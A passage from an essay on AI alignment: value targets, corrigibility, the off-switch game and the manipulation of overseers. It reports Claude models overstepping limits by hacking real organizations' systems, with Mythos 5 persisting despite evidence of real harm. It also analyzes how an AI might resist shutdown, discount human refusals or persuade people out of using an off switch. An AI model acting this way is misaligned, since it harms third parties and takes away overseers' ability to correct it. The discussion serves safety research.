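One alternative is to stop treating anyone's preferences as the target. In a November 2024 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the term "preferentist" for a set of assumptions behind most alignment work: that people roughly maximize a utility function, that rational agents maximize expected utility, and that an aligned AI satisfies the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many. They would keep reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off on a single scale. Everywhere else, they want AI systems to meet standards that suit the systems' social roles and are negotiated by the people affected. A general-purpose assistant, for example, would have to live up to the ideal of a good assistant.

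An example from Carroll and colleagues shows how this might help. Alice, who has health problems, tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order a burger. A machine that maximizes her preferences has to decide whether her earlier or later preferences count. A good human assistant might remind her of her earlier request and the reason for it, then do as she says. We can see that this is decent behaviour without ranking the lives Alice might lead.

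The standard of a good assistant is no more final than the wants it replaces, since people will revise it too. But they can revise it openly, as they have long done with the duties of doctors and lawyers, whereas a learned reward function may be unreadable even to the person it describes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their proposal as a research agenda and don't claim to have a decisive argument for any part of it. The builder would also still have to do the second job, which is to make a machine that cares about being a good assistant.

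### What people would want on reflection

In 2004, Yudkowsky made a more ambitious proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, in which the machine would aim at what people would want if they knew more and had reflected for longer. The proposal makes use of the fact that people revise their wants, by including those revisions in the target. The builder would have to specify the procedure for working out what people would want, but wouldn't need to know the result in advance.

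That procedure probably does not have a single result. People's conclusions depend on which arguments they hear first, their mood and whom they talk to. Ana might come out of ten years of reflection in a monastery with different values than after ten years in a university, and it's hard to say which Ana would have reflected properly without already favouring some values over others. Carroll and colleagues classify the proposal as the one of their eight rules that evaluates everything by a single privileged θ. They object that picking that θ takes a value judgement, and that serving it could still push people away from it, as happened to Derek.

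A defender can accept much of this. If nearly every way of reflecting leads people to condemn torture, a machine can act on that and leave alone the questions on which their conclusions differ. Even if they differ greatly, a future picked at random from the results of careful reflection might be far better than the present. The proposal can therefore still be useful if reflection is path-dependent, but its target is a range of acceptable answers.

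According to Benson-Tilsen's idea of essential provisionality, a mind's understanding of itself always adds to what there is to understand. If so, reflection may have no natural end. Somebody would have to choose when to stop, and the wants people had reached by then would still be open to revision. A machine could reasonably treat those wants as the best guess so far, but not as final.

### Do language models already do what people mean?

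By 2023, developers had built language models that handled everyday requests sensibly without any formal theory of value. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute should therefore consider alignment easier than they had before. They had written for years about the difficulty of specifying a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. Barnett thought GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was well on the way to providing one about as reliable as an ordinary person's judgement, since anyone could describe an outcome and ask the model to judge it. It also generally did what users meant, even when they worded it imprecisely. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, and he regarded extrapolated volition as something to hope for, not as a minimum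 requirement for human survival.

If an ordinary person's judgement is good enough, provisional wants seem much less worrying. A model that acts on what Ana means today can act differently tomorrow if she tells it to, and it never needs a list of everything she will come to care about. This is an advantage over a machine that learns her utility function once and then maximizes it.

Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a superintelligence to be good at predicting human judgements. He thought the hard part was getting it to prefer what people judge to be good. Another critic compared Barnett's function to one that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers what's good, which would be just as easy to program and wouldn't solve alignment. Barnett's defenders thought this was a poor analogy because a stranger on the phone lacks context and is slower than the machine, while a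 language model's grasp of human values can be part of the machine's own thinking.

One participant asked Yudkowsky how he knew that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and didn't have them. Another commenter replied by citing "Human wanting", and thought that many items in the essay described current AI systems poorly or not at all. This commenter thought the systems were either doing something entirely different from human wanting or imitating it rather badly, and leaned towards the first. If someone objected that "having preferences" is much simpler than what Benson-Tilsen describes, the commenter wanted to know what exactly the simpler thing is, and why anyone would expect today's training methods to keep working once AI systems are capable of more complicated kinds of wanting.

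The participant who had questioned Yudkowsky answered the first part by suggesting that a model might make decisions in light of its context, in such a way that training it to flatter people less is real evidence of control over what motivates it. This is a specific proposal for a simpler kind of wanting, but it gives no reason to expect the control to last. Elsewhere in the discussion, Vojta Kovarik was willing to grant that current models care about people's preferences. He thought the open question was whether powerful models would do so robustly, without also caring about other things and without breaking down under much stronger optimization.

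Whether training can achieve this depends partly on what corrects a bad preference. A system with false beliefs makes mistakes in whatever it does, so experience tends to correct those beliefs. One of Barnett's critics pointed out that bad values aren't corrected this way, since a system can be indifferent to human welfare and still be excellent at astrophysics. An opponent replied that developers decide what training penalizes and can penalize unkindness as heavily as bad physics. That's right, but they can only penalize conduct they notice and judge correctly.

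### Two marks of wanting in 2026 models

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which bears on two of Benson-Tilsen's nine marks, interpreting a goal sensibly and not pushing it to a harmful extreme. Anthropic had found four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during hacking exercises. The prompts described the exercises as simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online. The goal was to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target, and nobody who set it would have wanted an attack on a real company.

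Claude Mythos 5 did worst on both marks. It came across strong evidence that it was on the real internet, but kept describing its surroundings as simulated and carried on. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the system was real, it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown individual results without the episode's history, were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. This matters for Barnett's argument because the model was capable of the right judgement, and a fresh copy might have given it if asked, but that judgement didn't control what the model did in the middle of a task.

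The other models did somewhat better. An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified the systems as real, although in most reruns it continued. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as covered by the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

The conditions were unusual. The exercises called for hacking, the prompts didn't state which systems were off limits, and the models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious, but most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the model had little opportunity to do anything similar. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the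 newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the setting was simulated, which was true in this case.

Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise. The models persisted for 10 to 34 hours, and Mythos 5 looked for another route whenever one was blocked. This persistence counts as wanting in the thin sense, and it is a better answer to the commenter's question about a simpler kind of wanting than anyone gave in 2023. The simpler kind isn't enough, though, because persistence made the failures worse. The lower rates in the newer models suggest that training can supply some of what was missing, but when a model has correctly recognized a test, its behavior there is only weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

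## From revisable wants to an AI open to correction

A machine that acts on a wrong or outdated idea of what people want will go on doing so until someone corrects it. An AI is corrigible if it lets its operators correct, change or stop it, and does not work against them when they try. Benson-Tilsen closes "Human wanting" by arguing that an AGI must be corrigible all the way through. He takes only a few sentences over it, and the steps are these:

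- An aligned AGI helps bring about what humanity wants, so human wanting is half of a joint system.
- Human wanting is provisional, meaning that it ought to stay open to revision.
- The AGI must therefore be correctable.
- Every aspect of the AGI bears on how the joint system wants.
- So every aspect of the AGI must be correctable.

Every aspect of the AGI matters, not just its goals. Suppose the mother who wants her son to thrive has an AI to help her, and its stated goal is exactly what she asked for. If the AI measures thriving by school marks, mistakes the son's silence for contentment, or never plans beyond the end of term, she and the AI will in effect be pursuing something else, and rewriting the goal would not fix any of these problems.

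In *Ah Motiva 2*, Benson-Tilsen argues that human values are spread through the mind in much this way. A friendship consists partly of habits of attention, such as spotting the friend in the street more easily than an acquaintance, and partly of activities that go better when the friend is there. Without these habits and activities, a warm feeling at meeting the friend might soon fade. Benson-Tilsen allows that a more cleanly designed mind might keep its values separate from its abilities, and its builder might then need to keep fewer parts open to correction. But he suspects the separation could never be complete. To value blueberries, a mind has to know what blueberries are, so the value depends on whatever the mind uses to learn about the world.

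### A correction that ends correction

Someone might order the AGI to ignore all instructions from then on, or to obey one person forever. Benson-Tilsen thinks that if the AGI recognizes that a correction would ruin its correctability, it should warn the person and then allow the correction. He compares this to the paradox of tolerance, the puzzle of whether a tolerant society should tolerate people who would abolish tolerance.

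He doesn't defend this answer, but there is a good reason for it. An AGI that could veto such corrections would have to judge which corrections qualified. If nobody could overrule that judgement, part of the AGI would be closed to correction. The AGI might also start to see ordinary corrections as ruinous.

However, his own premise also counts against the answer. If people ought to keep their wants open to revision, they have a strong reason not to give an order that rules out all later revision, and anyone who came to regret it couldn't take it back. A warning helps a person who hasn't understood what she is ordering, but it doesn't stop someone who understands and wants to shut everyone else out.

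The premise also doesn't settle who may make the corrections. Even if a want ought to be open to revision, that might mean revision by the person who has it, by her family or by a vote. An AGI that accepts corrections from a company's staff will be revised differently from one that accepts them from a government or from each user. To get from humanity's provisional wants to an operator's right to correct the AGI, Benson-Tilsen would have to add that the operator will use that right on everyone's behalf.

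### Following changes without taking orders

An AI could also keep up with every change in what people want without ever obeying a correction. The machine that plans Ana's evenings might detect her shift from techno to jazz and book accordingly, but give her no way to overrule it or switch it off. To show that she needs an off switch, we have to add that the machine will sometimes get her wants wrong in ways that only she can notice. This is likely if many of her wants are inexplicit, since she may discover that a plan is wrong only when she sees it. But this added premise is about the machine's reliability as well as her wants.

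*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) tries to show that a machine of this kind would have its own reasons to let people overrule it. The model is an assistance game, in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences while uncertain what they are. A robot has a plan worth u to the person. It can carry out the plan at once without asking her, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the plan and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

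A rational person allows the plan only when u is at least 0. By waiting, the robot therefore secures u when u is positive and 0 when it isn't. Compared with the better of its other two options, it gains

E[max(u, 0)] − max(E[u], 0),

where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the plan might be good and might be bad. For illustration, suppose u is either +10 or −10, and the robot gives +10 a 60% chance. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6, because the person will block the plan if it is bad, so the robot gains 4 by deferring to her.

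This depends on the person choosing well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But even a small chance of error can make asking the worse choice. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) imagines an assistant, Rob, who is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking it outright is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer will misrepresent what she prefers, perhaps because he mishears her or she is deceiving herself, Rob does better to book without asking.

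Inexplicit and hidden wants make this objection stronger, because an AI that knows people have them has a reason to discount their refusals. Some of what makes an AI likely to need correction therefore also makes it less likely to accept correction. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that if the person's rationality is limited, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences.

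### When the AI has learned enough

As the robot learns, its uncertainty shrinks. Once it is 99% sure that the plan is worth +10, acting at once is worth 9.8 and asking first is worth 9.9. If interrupting the person subtracts 0.2 from the value of asking, the robot does better to act without asking.

*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the reference site Arbital, turns this into a general objection. An AI that defers only because it is uncertain would do even better by learning what people want and then acting on its own. Suppose it doesn't know which of two goals is right. To use invented numbers, a compromise between them would score 30 by the right goal, people left to themselves would score 60, and an AI that knew the right goal would score 100. The AI would rather shut down than pursue the compromise, but it would most prefer to avoid shutdown, study people until it knew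 the goal, and then pursue it. An AI that expects to learn the goal later therefore has a reason to resist shutdown now.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. In their game, the robot can learn about the person's preferences only from what she does with the switch. They say that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself.

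Designers might try to make the AI believe that it can't learn the right goal by watching people. Arbital explains why this fails. The AI defers to people because it believes they act on the right goal, and if they do, watching them gives evidence about that goal. If no evidence could show which goal is right, the AI would average over the possible goals and treat the result as a fixed goal.

An AI that has learned what people want may no longer need correcting, but its builder would still need a learning procedure that reaches the right answer given unlimited data. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this point in a comment on *Updated Deference Is Not a Strong Argument Against the Utility Uncertainty Approach to Alignment*, a post that defends building AI systems that are uncertain about their goals, though it grants that the approach may have other problems. Many researchers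 think designing such a procedure is very difficult, and had hoped that corrigibility would spare them from having to do it.

Scott Alexander gives a comic example of the danger in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). An AI built to satisfy human preferences decides to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Because it is unsure only about the colour, it has a reason to ask people which one they prefer, but no reason to let anyone stop it from making the paperclips.

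### An AI that distrusts its own goals

According to Arbital, the AI would have to believe that its whole way of working out the right goal might be flawed, and that more evidence might not help. In *Ah Motiva 2*, tsvibt describes how such a mind might think. After finding a plan that it expects to have good results, it reflects that the plan and its idea of what counts as good both came from people's flawed attempt to build a delegate. The plan may look good because it is good, or because something went wrong when they built the AI.

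A mind like this treats its goals as stand-ins for a goal it doesn't know. It suspects itself of Goodharting, or pursuing a stand-in so hard that the stand-in no longer tracks the real goal. Benson-Tilsen compares this with FIAT, his hypothesis about where values come from. Under FIAT, however, people adopt the purpose they infer, while the corrigible mind stays open to its builders telling it that it has inferred wrongly.

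This attitude would answer the objection about fully updated deference, but nobody knows how to produce it. Arbital notes that a decision-making system generally trusts the conclusions it draws from its current beliefs, so a system that learned of a flaw in itself would be expected to adjust for the flaw and carry on. Thornley (2024) makes a related difficulty precise with three theorems in *The shutdown problem*. They suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause their shutdown button being pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so. He hopes the theorems will guide the search for a design that avoids this behavior.

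### What changing wants add

Changing wants give an AI a more ordinary reason to keep asking, because old answers go out of date. Take the robot that is 99% sure its plan is worth +10, and add a 10% chance that the person's want has reversed since the robot learned about it. The chance that the plan is worth +10 is now

0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.892.

Waiting is worth 8.92 on average, and acting at once is worth 7.84. The robot gains about 1.1 by deferring, well above the 0.2 penalty for asking. This is only an illustration, but it shows how a machine could have a lasting reason to consult people if their wants keep changing.

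The machine has this reason to ask only while it can't predict the changes. If it can tell from Ana's messages whether her want has reversed, it is again 99% sure of what she wants. The gain from asking drops back to 0.1, and the machine will follow her changing wants without asking her.

The problem gets worse if the machine can influence how the person's wants change. The calculation assumes that the machine judges its plan by what she wants when it acts, so if it can first talk her into wanting the plan, it gets the full 10. Asking is worth 8.92 − 0.2 = 8.72, so the machine does better to persuade her whenever persuasion is sure to work and reduces the payoff by less than 1.28. She keeps her off switch but no longer wants to use it. Neth leaves this complication out of his analysis, but he notes that merely proposing something may change what a person prefers, and that an AI might have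 an incentive to make preferences easier to satisfy.

### Counsel and manipulation

Corrigibility is therefore worth little unless the AI also refrains from manipulating the people who might correct it. But they will still want its advice, and advice also changes what people want. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AGI that would learn somewhat like the brain, reviews attempts to distinguish good advice from manipulation in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He concludes that none of them gives a robust definition.

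Byrnes thinks the everyday distinction between counsel and manipulation depends on a mistaken picture of free will. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and she presses it, we trace the act back to Bob's will instead of hers, as though his will had no causes. The better an AI can predict people, the less use it will have for this picture, because it will see all their desires as effects of their biology and their surroundings, which include the AI's own words. People also tend to choose between the words "counsel" and "manipulation" based on whether they like the influence.

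Max Harms, another alignment researcher, has suggested a stopgap in which the AI would incur a penalty for any difference, good or bad, between a person's values and what they would have been if it had done nothing. Harms admits that this would discourage even a harmless conversation about the history of philosophy. Byrnes objected that plain facts can change what people want. Harms replied that the penalty applies only to changes in terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake. The AI may tell someone that the store is closed, which changes their plan to go there, but it shouldn't tell them harrowing stories that change how much they care about pigs. Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated his objection, but said he had no good idea how to give a brain-like AI a goal that relies on such an abstract distinction.

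The distinction is also hard to apply to wants that are still taking shape. Suppose the mother of the deaf boy talks to an AI about deaf people's lives and comes to think he could thrive without learning to speak. She may have learned a better way to get what she always wanted, or she may now want something different. Her idea of thriving was too unfinished for us to tell which, so Harms's rule gives no clear answer.

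If a person had a fixed ranking of outcomes, manipulation would be easier to define, because any influence that altered the ranking would count. That test doesn't work when her wants can be revised, and the examples from Carroll and colleagues show that neither her earlier wants nor her later ones can safely replace the fixed ranking. Byrnes observes that an AI that simply wants paperclips avoids this difficulty because it can resist every change to its goal. People are still working out what they want, and when they object to manipulation they are partly expressing a wish about how that process should go, which in Benson-Tilsen's terms is a process value.

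Byrnes has more sympathy for an AI that supplies information without trying to steer what people end up wanting. But he thinks an AI can't explain a new and surprising idea well unless it cares whether people understand, and what they understand affects what they want. One commenter proposed that the AI should aim for people to understand the evidence fully, but not to reach any particular conclusion. This would rule out much manipulation, although the AI would still have to choose which evidence to explain.

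Other readers thought Byrnes was too gloomy. One said there are clear cases, such as people who consent to therapy or coaching. Someone replied that quite a few of them later feel manipulated by their therapist or coach. Another reader suggested telling an obedient AI to avoid anything the user would consider manipulation and to report borderline cases. A critic objected that an AI with some other aim could look for forms of influence the user wouldn't recognize, or steer her away from asking about them. The reader who made the suggestion thought that an AI that truly wanted to follow the instruction wouldn't look for ways around it. That's plausible, but it assumes the builder has already given the AI the right motivation.

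A commenter also suggested asking which changes people regard in advance as legitimate. Many people refuse heroin even though they expect that they would enjoy it and want more. The test works well for heroin, but the commenter expected a full account of legitimacy to be as complex as human values. Byrnes's case is strongest against relying on a definition to restrain a powerful AI that would gain from getting around it. If the AI has no such incentive, people's rough judgements about manipulation may be good enough.

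### Refusing harmful options

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith would rely less on getting an AI's goals right. In an essay in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he accepts that an AI pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals with enormous power could leave the world nearly worthless to people. But he thinks safety may depend mainly on the AI rejecting certain options, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power, which it could do without sharing human goals.

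The refusal has to apply to actions, not to their results. Someone with a strict rule against lying won't lie now, even to avoid telling five lies later. Similarly, Carlsmith's AI judges an action by whether it follows its instructions, so it lets people shut it down when they tell it to, even though it won't follow any instructions afterwards.

An AI like this has no reason to stop deferring once it has learned what people want, because its deference doesn't depend on uncertainty. It also doesn't need a finished account of their wants, since they can give it new instructions when they change their minds. Carlsmith therefore reaches a conclusion close to Benson-Tilsen's without assuming that wants are provisional. He asks for less than Benson-Tilsen, who wants every aspect of the AI open to correction. For Carlsmith, the AI has to behave corrigibly on the tasks and in the settings it actually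 faces, and people can help by limiting its opportunities to do harm.

Carlsmith takes seriously the worry that an AI trying hard to achieve some result will find a harmful route that its rules don't cover. He expects people to want some AI systems that pursue long-term results, so the worry won't go away. It is especially pressing for manipulation, because nobody can say exactly what a rule against manipulation forbids. Byrnes fears that an AI that wanted both to achieve some outcome and to respect social norms would gradually talk people into norms that allowed the outcome, while regarding this as helpful counsel. Carlsmith is more hopeful about AI systems of intermediate ability, which would have fewer ways to take over. But he thinks it would be extremely dangerous to depend on AI systems to turn down power if they are smarter than people and have strange motives. If people have to try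 it, he wants them to move on from it quickly.
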